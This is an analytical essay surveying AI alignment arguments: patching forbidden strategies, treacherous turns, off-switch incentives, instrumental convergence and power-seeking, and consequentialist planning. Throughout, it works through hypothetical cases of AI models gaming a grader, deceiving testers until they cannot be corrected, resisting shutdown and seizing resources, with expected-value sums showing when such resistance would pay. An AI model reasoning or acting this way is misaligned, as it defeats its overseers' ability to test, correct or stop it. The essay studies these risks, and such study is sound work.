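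In Yudkowsky's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After the programmers make it more capable, it learns about heroin and starts planning to give people the drug. They notice in time and add a penalty of 100 units of utility for giving people heroin. The AI turns to cocaine, so they penalise giving people any currently prohibited drug, and the AI starts to think about inventing a new one.

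The programmers then manage to define and ban a whole category of action, the AI forcibly giving people psychoactive drugs. The AI plans to build a separate machine to do it. They extend the ban to machines, and the AI plans to pay humans to do it. They ban that too, taking care not to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals, and the AI plans an advertising campaign to make people want heroin. They add a penalty for persuading people to use drugs, and the AI goes back to taking out the garbage. All seems well. But by the time the AI thinks of altering human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will.

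In symbols, the programmers replace the utility function $U_i$ with

$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$$

where the penalty $P_i$ is a large negative number for every outcome they had in mind and zero for all others. Anything they didn't have in mind keeps its old score, so it moves up the ranking as they push other things down.

The programmers in the story fail even under favorable conditions. They catch every plan before it happens, and until the end the AI neither deceives them nor resists editing. But their failure also depends on the goal never improving. Each patch removes some outcomes from the top of the AI's ranking, but the AI never learns from the patches why the programmers object to heroin.

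Yudkowsky lists three preconditions for the pattern. First, the AI must be a consequentialist, or run some other search that can find a substitute when one option is blocked. Second, the domain must be too rich for people to check every option. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that, if an ideal player dislikes the centre square, people can check every other square and be certain that none works like the centre. Third, the AI must lack an exact specification of what people value in the domain. A chess program has one because the rules define checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning.

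He also points to people who obey the letter of a law but not its spirit. When a government bans a profitable practice, the result is very often a similar practice that barely complies. A commenter on another post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, gives the example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Changes to the game's rules acted as patches, and according to the commenter, Eurisko found a nearby unblocked strategy several times.

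### Could the agent learn what the prohibitions are for?

The same post proposes a remedy in which the AI generalises from specific prohibitions. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, its owner forbids breaking white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. Instead of adding a rule for each colour, the owner could have the robot work out what the rules have in common and stop breaking vases. The post's more ambitious hope is that an AI could infer from rules like "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" that it shouldn't imprison small children.

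Yudkowsky doubted that a modest number of labelled examples would be enough to teach a concept. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules that poison people has a very complicated shape. People feel that "do X, but not in some weird, worthless way" should be a simple instruction because their minds have already done the simplifying. If human values are that complex, a list of labelled examples will leave many dimensions of the concept unspecified.

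Several readers of the post disagreed. One argued that neural networks tend to learn simple, smooth rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another pointed out that a child whose grandfather yells at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other vases. But a third reader noted that the wrong rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits the data at least as well as whatever they hoped to teach. The post's author later called it an old post and said they no longer really agreed with it.

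The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a similar case about current systems in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He criticises a formal result that assumes training puts no limits on behaviour in unfamiliar situations. He argues that today's models learn what theft is and apply the idea to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake.

The objectors seem to be right about everyday concepts. A current language model that reads "don't edit the tests" and then alters the grader has probably understood the instruction. The agent in the test example may have understood too. It could correctly predict that the company would object and still alter the grader, because its goal is only to get a pass recorded. Good generalisation solves the problem if it applies to the agent's goal, but helps much less if it applies only to the agent's knowledge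 of what people want.

### Would anyone build it that way?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments on the Arbital entry. He agreed with most of it but thought it described a machine that nobody sensible would build. He wrote that a system that maximises X, with an ad hoc penalty for some bad ways of getting X, "looks totally doomed" for many reasons, and the nearest unblocked strategy is only one of them. He took the problem as an argument against giving an AI any explicit, directly defined goal. If you can't define what you want, he wrote, you have to build a system that doesn't maximise a goal you have defined.

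Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky about what other researchers mean when they say that this isn't a real problem. Yudkowsky tends to assume that such a person would build the doomed machine, while Christiano more often assumes that they expect sophisticated AI not to work that way. Christiano thought reasonable people would mostly explore designs that work, or that fail for subtle reasons.

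Yudkowsky had trouble finding a proposition on which he and Christiano differed. His best guess was that they disagreed about whether advanced agents will be consequentialists, or will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Yudkowsky thought such agents would. He expected Christiano to say no and to cite approval-directed agents, which do whatever they predict an overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that approval-directed agents would turn out to maximise something too, once somebody spelled out the design in enough detail. He also promised to edit the entry to state the problem's preconditions.

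In the test example, suppose the company drops its prohibitions and tells the agent to earn the supervisor's approval. If the agent searches widely for whatever produces the highest rating, it could flatter or mislead the supervisor instead of gaming the grader. If it only considers ordinary programming steps and asks which of them the supervisor would endorse, those options aren't available. Christiano's reply therefore deals with the crude design, a bad goal with a list of exceptions, but not with every design that searches hard for a high score. The two of them didn't settle how many of the alternatives would search that way.

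### When new options come into view

Arbital's *Context disaster* explains why Yudkowsky didn't think a company could avoid all this just by watching the agent while it is weak and releasing it only if it behaves well. Draws from a barrel give statistical guarantees only about later draws from the same barrel. An AI that has become much more capable is, in the relevant sense, a different barrel, so its earlier good behavior gives no such guarantee about its later behavior.

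Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies that the agent can find while it is weak, and $\Pi_2$ the larger set that it can find later. U is its utility function. V measures what people really value, with zero for a world in which nobody ran the AI at all. The entry's problem of "more options, more problems" arises when

$$\pi_i^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_i} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1^{*}] > 0 > \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_2^{*}]$$

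The agent maximises the same U both times, but the best policy changes from one that is good for people to one that is bad for them when the set of policies grows, as in the first two rows of the table. This requires no deceit, and while the set is small, even the agent may expect everything to turn out well.

One mechanism behind this is what Yudkowsky calls Goodhart's Curse. If the score U only approximates the true value V, choosing the option with the highest U also selects for options where U overrates V, and the effect gets worse as the number of options grows. If the values and the errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, about half of any high score reflects real value, so searching harder still improves the outcome, though by less than the increase in U. Searching harder makes the outcome worse when extreme errors are more common than extreme real value. Yudkowsky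 expects this where an agent can find options as odd as tampering with brains.

The entry's other main mechanism, the treacherous turn, does involve deceit. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The agent realises that its preferences differ from its programmers' and that they would edit it if they knew, so it behaves as they hope until they can no longer stop it. In one version of the happiness story, the AI remembers an earlier edit and stays away from heroin for this reason.

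The philosopher John Danaher summarised the opposing view as the "safety test objection", which holds that rigorous testing in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is friendly. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy in which someone promises to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a crook steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you ask him for five-dollar bills, and he hands them over. Both an altruist and a crook would do that, so it is almost no evidence of which he is.

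Danaher found this alarming because it seems to mean that no evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky accepted the conclusion only for evidence from short-term outward behaviour. Evidence could still come from other sources, such as monitoring and permanently logging the AI's thought processes to catch its first intention to hide them.

Even for outward behaviour, the con man is the extreme case, since he never makes a mistake. If a deceptive agent gives itself away in 5% of tests, independently, its chance of passing 100 tests is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Testing is therefore much better at catching clumsy deceivers than perfect ones. It also can't catch an honest agent that hasn't yet thought of the grader, however many tests it passes.

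### The off-switch sum

People could still turn the agent off when it misbehaves, unless it has a reason to prevent that. Suppose an agent expects its operators to shut it down before it finishes a task with a probability of 20%. If they leave it running, it succeeds with a probability of 0.9, and if they shut it down, it fails. Leaving the switch alone gives it a chance of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Disabling the switch gives it 0.9 minus the cost c of doing so, in lost chances of success. Resistance therefore pays when

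$$0.9 - c > 0.72, \quad \text{that is, when } c < 0.18$$

In general, the cost has to be less than the probability of shutdown times the probability of success if left running.

An agent can make this calculation only if it has the strategic awareness described in the previous section, so that it knows people can turn it off and that its task would then stop. It also needs some idea of how likely a shutdown is, and it must know at least one action that would change those odds and what it would have to give up to take that action.

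The calculation also assumes that resistance always works. Suppose that resisting takes no resources but succeeds only with probability r, and that the operators shut the agent down at once if they catch it. Resistance is then the better choice only if 0.9r is greater than 0.72, so r has to be above 0.8. An agent that thinks it has a 50% chance of success does better to cooperate for now, and its cooperation is little evidence of what it would do if its chances were better.

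Finally, the agent takes its goal for granted. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. If the robot takes its reward function for granted, it has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. If it is unsure how good its action is, it can treat the human's decision as information. For an action with an 80% chance of being worth +1 and a 20% chance of being worth −2, acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average. Waiting for a human who stops the action exactly when it is bad is worth 0.8, so the robot has an incentive to keep its switch. If the human makes the wrong call in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 0.8 − 1.2e, which is still better than acting at once if e is below a third.

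This remedy can fail when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which models this case, the AI may have an incentive to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational, because the AI may know something that it can't pass on to the human. If one side knows everything that the other knows, that side can safely make the decision alone. But a very capable AI may well be the better-informed side, and then this result doesn't assure the human of a working switch.

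A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that this incentive is more general. As Thorstad restates it, an agent can try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. The theorem rests on six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it has no preference about tampering with the button in itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, Thornley's results show that patience and the ability to discriminate between options, which make an agent useful, can strengthen this incentive. The sum above suggests why. A patient agent gives more weight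 to the future success that a shutdown would prevent, and a discriminating agent is rarely indifferent between running and not running.

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but he thinks it leaves out what happens when people ask the agent to stop. A request is evidence that something may be badly wrong. Suppose an agent rates a catastrophe at −100, and the request raises its estimate of the chance of one from zero to 1%. The expected loss is then 1, more than the 0.9 it hoped to gain by carrying on, so it stops. An agent that respects human wishes also has a reason not to tamper with the button after a request, even if it wouldn't otherwise mind doing so. Thorstad admits that an AI might not always do what people want, but he compares this to his dog's disobedience, which doesn't put his life in danger.

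This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem alone proves that catastrophe is likely, but it works only for an agent that already gives considerable weight to human welfare or wishes. An agent that cares only about a recorded pass gives them none. Neither the sum nor the theorem can settle whether an AI would be so indifferent. Thorstad wants people who predict catastrophe to defend the assumption that it would be, while Yudkowsky thinks that human values are too complicated to get into an AI by default.

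### Listing what the agent may do

Because patching fails, Yudkowsky preferred an AI that works within a set of strategies people have actively approved to one that may do anything they have not banned. If designers overlook a dangerous option, the agent may still take it under a list of forbidden actions, but not under a list of permitted ones. In the test example, a rule that the agent may only change the program's source code forbids interfering with the grader, the tests or the supervisor, as well as all the tricks that nobody has thought of yet. The rule also forbids good ideas that nobody listed, such as replacing a faulty library.

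No one can write out every acceptable action either, so the agent has to generalise from approved examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes that it do so as cautiously as it reasonably can. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but it includes −1 and astronomically large numbers. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and includes far fewer numbers, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" includes fewer still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the most cautious rule, but it is useless because it never allows anything new.

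The entry's example is making a burrito that is safe to eat. If the AI learns the simplest concept of a burrito, its makers have to think of every poison and show it examples. An example with botulinum toxin may not help it rule out ricin, and one with ricin may not help it rule out radioactive iodine. If the AI instead learns the narrowest simple concept that covers five good burritos, it has a reason to exclude all three poisons, because none of the five contained them. The same caution can apply to plans. The AI would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a burrito with nanomachines, and if a plan needed an unusual step, it could flag that step and ask about it.

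Yudkowsky didn't claim that conservative planning solves the problem. A powerful search for the best permitted option is also a search for dangerous options mistakenly classed as normal, and asking the user is only as reliable as the user's judgement. Caution about means also doesn't fix a bad goal. In the entry's example, a conservative planner whose goal is to produce smiles might avoid inventing new drugs and use an existing one, such as heroin.

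The test example also has this kind of loophole. An agent that may change only the source code could write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The tests would pass and the agent would have followed the rule, but the bug would remain. To prevent this, the agent has to learn from past repairs that a repair makes the program work, not just that it changes the source code.

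## Would agents with very different goals all seek power?

The off-switch calculation concerned one agent with one task, but some philosophers and computer scientists defend a much broader claim, called instrumental convergence. They argue that agents with almost any goal would want to stay in operation and gain resources, because both help with nearly everything. These would be instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with another goal, rather than final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. If the claim is true, a capable agent could still be dangerous even if its final goal were harmless, such as calculating digits of pi.

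### Shared means to different ends

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the AI feels. He pointed out that people don't have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them keeps most people out of trouble.

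Bostrom's own formulation has two parts. Having certain things would increase an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. He takes this to imply that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He names five:

- *self-preservation*, because an agent that is still around can go on working towards its goal;
- *goal-content integrity*, or keeping its final goals unchanged, because a future self with other goals would stop pursuing the present ones;
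- *cognitive enhancement*, because better reasoning leads to better decisions;
- *technological perfection*, because better technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs;
- *resource acquisition*, because matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project.

Bostrom also listed exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much intelligence itself. Intelligence can also stop being useful. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile if it takes too much effort or if rivals already hold them. Bostrom's boldest predictions, such as endless expansion into space, are about a superintelligence that can develop technology easily and has no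 serious rivals.

### One door or three

Bostrom argued informally, but in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the claim for Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones.

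Suppose an agent faces two doors. The first opens into a room that it can never leave. The second opens into a corridor that leads to three such rooms. If the agent is patient enough, only the reward of the room where it ends up matters. We don't know its goal, so let the four rooms' rewards be independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each room is then equally likely to be the best, and ties have a probability of zero, so

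$$P(\text{the best room is behind the second door}) = \frac{3}{4}$$

With n rooms behind the second door, the probability is n/(n + 1), or 99% for 99 rooms.

The theorem doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be distributed among the rooms in 24 ways. The 10 is behind the first door in 6 of them and behind the second in 18. Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. They swap the rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many of the resulting reward functions favour each action. Under certain conditions, if the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another, at least as many of these functions favour the action with the larger set. A copy has the same structure but may consist of different states, so each room behind the second door is a copy of the one behind the first.

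Suppose the room behind the first door represents being switched off, which is also a state the agent can't leave. Most reward functions then make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man with a ghost to the player's left. Going left ends the game, while other directions leave thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

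They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there on average across possible goals, not counting the reward of s itself:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here R is a reward function and V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the room behind the first door has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

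More power doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so an action that is much better for a few goals can have a higher average even if it is slightly worse for most. For example, if an action scores 10 points higher than the alternative on one goal and 1 point lower on each of two others, it does better on average but is the worse choice for two of the three goals.

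### What the theorem takes for granted

The agent in the theorem always chooses optimally and operates in a finite world whose current state it can fully observe. Real agents see only part of their situation and are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to apply to such agents too but didn't prove it.

The agent also has to care about the future. When γ is 0, it compares only the next state on each side, which in the example means the first room and the corridor. If their rewards are drawn from the same distribution, each door is equally likely to be better, and the bias disappears. The theorem that covers the widest range of environments assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward, where γ is 1.

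The most important assumption is that every way of rearranging the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues admit that this ignores the fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The result also implies that a robot will tend not to spend the rest of time at any one spot on the floor, because there are so many other spots, so it isn't specific to shutdown.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent takes power away from people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they said they didn't yet understand formally when that happens. One person's power can be compatible with another's. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one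 of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way.

### How strong is the bias?

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what follows if an agent's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and randomly assigns how much it values each possible world, meaning each complete history of everything that happens. He assumes that every world has the same expected value, that values are as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it, and that each world's value is independent of any other's.

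On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. But Gallow finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. These biases can be small. In his example of the first, the probabilities that Sia chooses each of three acts, which leave different amounts to chance, are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

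Gallow argues that even a large bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Most of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play. He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

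A reader of the draft objected that, for most random goals, an agent would do best to gain technology and resources early and use them later. Gallow answered that plans of this kind are more numerous but also less predictable, so two of the biases he described work against each other, and he didn't know which would be stronger. The reader's response seems to be the best one: comparing plans two at a time doesn't show what the best plan is likely to be. In the door example, any given room behind the second door is better than the first room only half the time, but the best room is behind the second door three times in four. Similarly, nearly all of the best plans could begin with gaining technology or resources, even if no single plan of that kind is more likely than not to beat a given alternative.

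To set both biases aside, the reader proposed a fully predictable world in which technology doesn't change the number of available actions, and thought that gaining technology would still be useful. Whether this is right depends on Gallow's assumption that the values of different worlds are independent. Suppose an agent has ten moves to bring a pointer from 0 as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each move shifts the pointer by 0.01 in either direction or leaves it in place. The agent can also use its first move to get a better tool, which lets each of the other nine moves shift the pointer by 0.1 instead of 0.01. Getting the tool is better for every target more than 0.15 from the start, which is 85% of the range. But if each position had its own independent value, only the number of reachable positions would matter, which is 21 without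 the tool and 19 with it. The tool is useful because the agent values nearby positions similarly, as almost any recognisable goal would require. Several readers objected to the independence assumption for this reason.

The same consideration is a problem for the door example. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless sheep-counting states that the agent can never leave. If there are 1,000 equally permanent sheep-counting states behind the first door and three ordinary rooms behind the second, the probability that the best state is behind the first door is 1000/1003, or 99.7%. If this correctly predicts what agents would choose, designers can make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But the prediction may fail because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting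 states are much alike. In that case, counting states is not a good guide to how agents would treat shutdown either.

The second conclusion is more plausible, but it doesn't refute instrumental convergence. An agent that values all the sheep-counting states equally can treat them as one state, and the chance that the best state is behind the first door goes back to one in four. The argument depends on how many outcomes differ in ways the agent cares about, and we can't learn that by counting the states in a model.

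Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In a simple case, Sia can keep her desires and choose the better of two prizes, or change them and get a prize chosen according to her new desires. If the values of the three possible results are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times in three. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the general claim that agents have an instrumental reason to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't thereby failing to take a means to one of its goals, because it no longer has that goal. This seems right about the moment after the change. But an agent that chooses by predicted consequences can foresee that letting its goal change would serve its present goal less well, which gives it a reason to prevent the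 change.

### When positions can't be ranked by power

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. He assumes only that we have no more reason to expect the agent to favour one outcome than another, that we can't rule out any utility function, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He doesn't need to assume independent values or count states.

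If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first. Survival is usually such a position, because an agent that survives could usually do nothing and get the same future that would come about without it. If extra resources expand the set of lotteries in every direction, an agent with a random goal will almost certainly want them, and it may take risks to get them. For example, suppose it expects a utility of 0.9 with the resources and 0.6 without them. If an attempt to get them fails with probability p, and failure leaves the agent with a utility of 0, trying is worthwhile when 0.9(1 − p) is greater than 0.6, which means p is below one third.

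But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover them all and still predict which position a random agent would favour. In a case with four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other position lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The better position depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

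| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Neither position is simply more powerful than the other. We have to know something about an agent's goals to predict which one it will choose, but the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to make that unnecessary. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction.

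He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position is better, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The gaps in the ranking may not matter much if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining such power. But if they live in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, the thesis may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

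Someone worried about AI could reply that the exception is the case they have in mind, and that Tarsney's ranking usually also covers the choice between surviving and being destroyed. This reply is good but incomplete, because the survival argument compares positions, not the actions needed to reach them. For most goals, staying in operation may be better than shutdown, while fighting the operators to prevent shutdown is worse.

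### Would agents pursue what would help them?

Thorstad's main objection is that even if certain things would help agents reach a wide range of goals, it doesn't follow that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them. The argument for catastrophe, he says, requires the even stronger claim that agents would pursue these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

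He doesn't think rearranging an agent's values closes the gap. Suppose he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we assign the four values to the four acts in every possible way, a crime comes out best in 18 of 24 cases, just as the second door did. But we learn almost nothing from this about how likely he is to commit a crime, because he didn't get his values by a random shuffle. He argues that an AI with a reasonable capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training wouldn't get its values that way either.

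Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. One program, rewarded when it saw no dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, meant to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he points out that these were simple systems and that nothing they did came close to the indifference to people that a catastrophe would require. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

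The best reply, which doesn't depend on goals being random, is that if a tendency to seek power is useful for most goals, training has to remove or outweigh it, and developers may be unable to tell before release whether it has. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about". GPT-4o's answer shows that it had learned which response people would approve of, but that is weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do when it had something to gain.

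With this reply, the role of instrumental convergence changes to explaining why an agent that gives people's interests too little weight could be dangerous whatever else it wants. It gives no reason to expect training to produce such an agent, so any argument that training will do so has to rest on evidence about training and behaviour.

### What breadth adds

Instrumental convergence also occurs inside narrow domains, where it is harmless. Staying alive in an Atari game helps an agent that is trying to finish the game, and it also helps one that earns rewards for satisfying its curiosity. A chess program that avoids getting its pieces trapped is keeping its options open too. The dangerous versions appear only when an agent's model and actions reach beyond its task:

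| Instrumental goal | In a chess program | In an agent that plans across the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Avoiding checkmate | Preventing shutdown |
| Resources | Keeping valuable pieces | Gaining money and computing power |
| Better thinking | Using its time on the hardest positions | Improving its code or hardware |
| Keeping its goal | None, because no move changes the goal | Preventing people from retraining it |

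Preventing shutdown requires both strategic awareness and planning across domains. To have a reason to protect its goal, an agent must also know that it has a goal, that people can change it, and that its actions affect whether they do.

Resources are also more useful to an agent that can act in many domains. A program that can only make chess moves has no use for money, but an agent that understands markets, software and people can turn money into computing power, expert help or legal protection, and use those to get other resources. Resources can therefore be useful to such an agent even if its goal is narrow. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use resources from the rest of the universe to build defences and to compute better ways of running the planet.

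But a broad agent can also see more of the drawbacks of seeking power. It knows that owners guard their property and that operators watch for theft. It may know that it can get what it needs by asking or paying. How much power it seeks depends on these drawbacks and alternatives, as well as on how many uses it has for power.

### Small and short-lived goals

A modest goal weakens the bias. Suppose an agent in the door example needs only a good enough room rather than the best one, and each room has a 50% chance of qualifying. The second door is then strictly better for about 44% of goals, the first is strictly better for about 6%, and the agent is indifferent for the remaining half. If each room has a 99% chance of qualifying, the agent is indifferent for about 99% of goals.

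An agent that is indifferent to gaining more power is only safe if it has some reason to hold back. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep counting them to make sure, and keep acquiring resources for further checks, as long as this has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do. Suppose it starts with a 1% doubt and each check halves what remains. The first four checks reduce the doubt by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 percentage points. If each check has a downside that the agent weighs as equal to 0.1 points, it stops after three. But if the downside falls only on people, and the agent gives them no weight, it keeps checking.

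An agent has less reason to build up power for a short task, because the task would end before the extra power made up for the time spent gaining it. If an agent could double its working speed by gathering resources for ten days, doing so would save time only on a job that would otherwise take more than 20 days. Gallow makes the same point about a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, since enhancing its intelligence or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

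A deadline doesn't rule out quick ways of gaining control, though. The agent that wants a passing test on record can alter the grader in minutes, and it still has a reason to prevent any shutdown before the test ends. Short-lived goals therefore protect better against the slow accumulation of power than against harmful shortcuts.

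## Will capable AI systems choose actions by their consequences?

If a coding agent alters the grader so that a pass will be recorded, it has chosen that action for its effect. An agent that repairs code out of habit may never consider altering the grader, even if it could explain the trick if asked. The warnings about forbidden strategies, off-switches and power apply to agents that choose actions for their effects. Yudkowsky expects capable AI systems to choose actions this way, whatever their designers intend. His critics think a system could be very capable and still act mostly from habit, character or rules.

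### Outcomes that are hard to reach

Yudkowsky had earlier measured optimisation by how rare equally good solutions are. He wants people to understand this ability to find rare solutions before they ask what mechanism produces it.

He treats plans the same way. Suppose a device prints whichever instructions would in fact lead to the most paperclips. Whether disabling the programmers would lead to more paperclips depends on the world, not on the device, and if it would, the instructions will include it. On this view, any sufficiently strong search for effective plans will find the same harmful ones, whatever kind of program does the searching.

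In a debate with Yudkowsky, AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that minds might naturally work by something like deontology, which means following rules about how to act. Yudkowsky replied that rulebooks are unwieldy because even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour in a complicated world. If the right action depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, a rulebook that covers every combination needs $2^{20}$ entries, or about a million, and each further fact doubles the number. An agent that can predict what its actions will do needs only a model of how the facts affect the result. Ngo accepted that consequentialism is valuable for this reason, but he kept a narrower claim, that an AI's highest-level goals could as easily be about obeying rules as about producing outcomes.

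However, an AI produces the kinds of plan it learned to produce in training, not a random sample of all the plans that would work. Its plans might therefore not include a harmful step even if most effective plans for the same goal do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asks why a system would use any kind of action to reach its outcomes rather than only actions from one domain. Some things also reach narrow outcomes with no model of anything, such as a fire that reliably turns a forest to ash.

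A fire, however, can produce only one outcome, and nobody can redirect it toward a different one. People want to use capable AI for many different goals, including ones that nobody has reached before. It is hard to see how a system could pursue such goals well without something that works like prediction. The paperclip device doesn't settle the separate question of whether the system would use those predictions to choose among all its possible actions or only among acceptable ways of doing the job.

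### How training could produce a planner

Strong optimisation can create planners that nobody designed, as natural selection did with humans. According to Arbital, an AI might also have to be consequentialist about its own thinking to be useful enough, choosing which thoughts to pursue by their likely results.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that training an AI to succeed produces something like wanting. They use "wanting" to mean that the system keeps steering towards a result and works around obstacles, not that it has a feeling. They say training favours this behaviour because it succeeds more often.

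A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a task contains several obstacles, and any one approach to an obstacle works 80% of the time. A policy that stops when an approach fails has an 80% chance of getting past each obstacle, while one that detects the failure and tries one alternative, which also works 80% of the time, has a 96% chance.

| Obstacles in the task | Success if the policy stops at a failure | Success if it tries one alternative | Ratio |
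|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 96% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 33% | 82% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 44% | 38 |

Persistence hardly matters on short tasks, but on long ones almost all the rewarded attempts come from the persistent policy, so training strengthens it. One participant in the 2026 dispute over Amodei's essay, described below, similarly suggested that long or uncertain delays between action and feedback select for planning, while short ones select for imitation. When language models learn from text, they get immediate feedback on each predicted word, and they mostly imitate. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go, learned from whole games and clearly plans.

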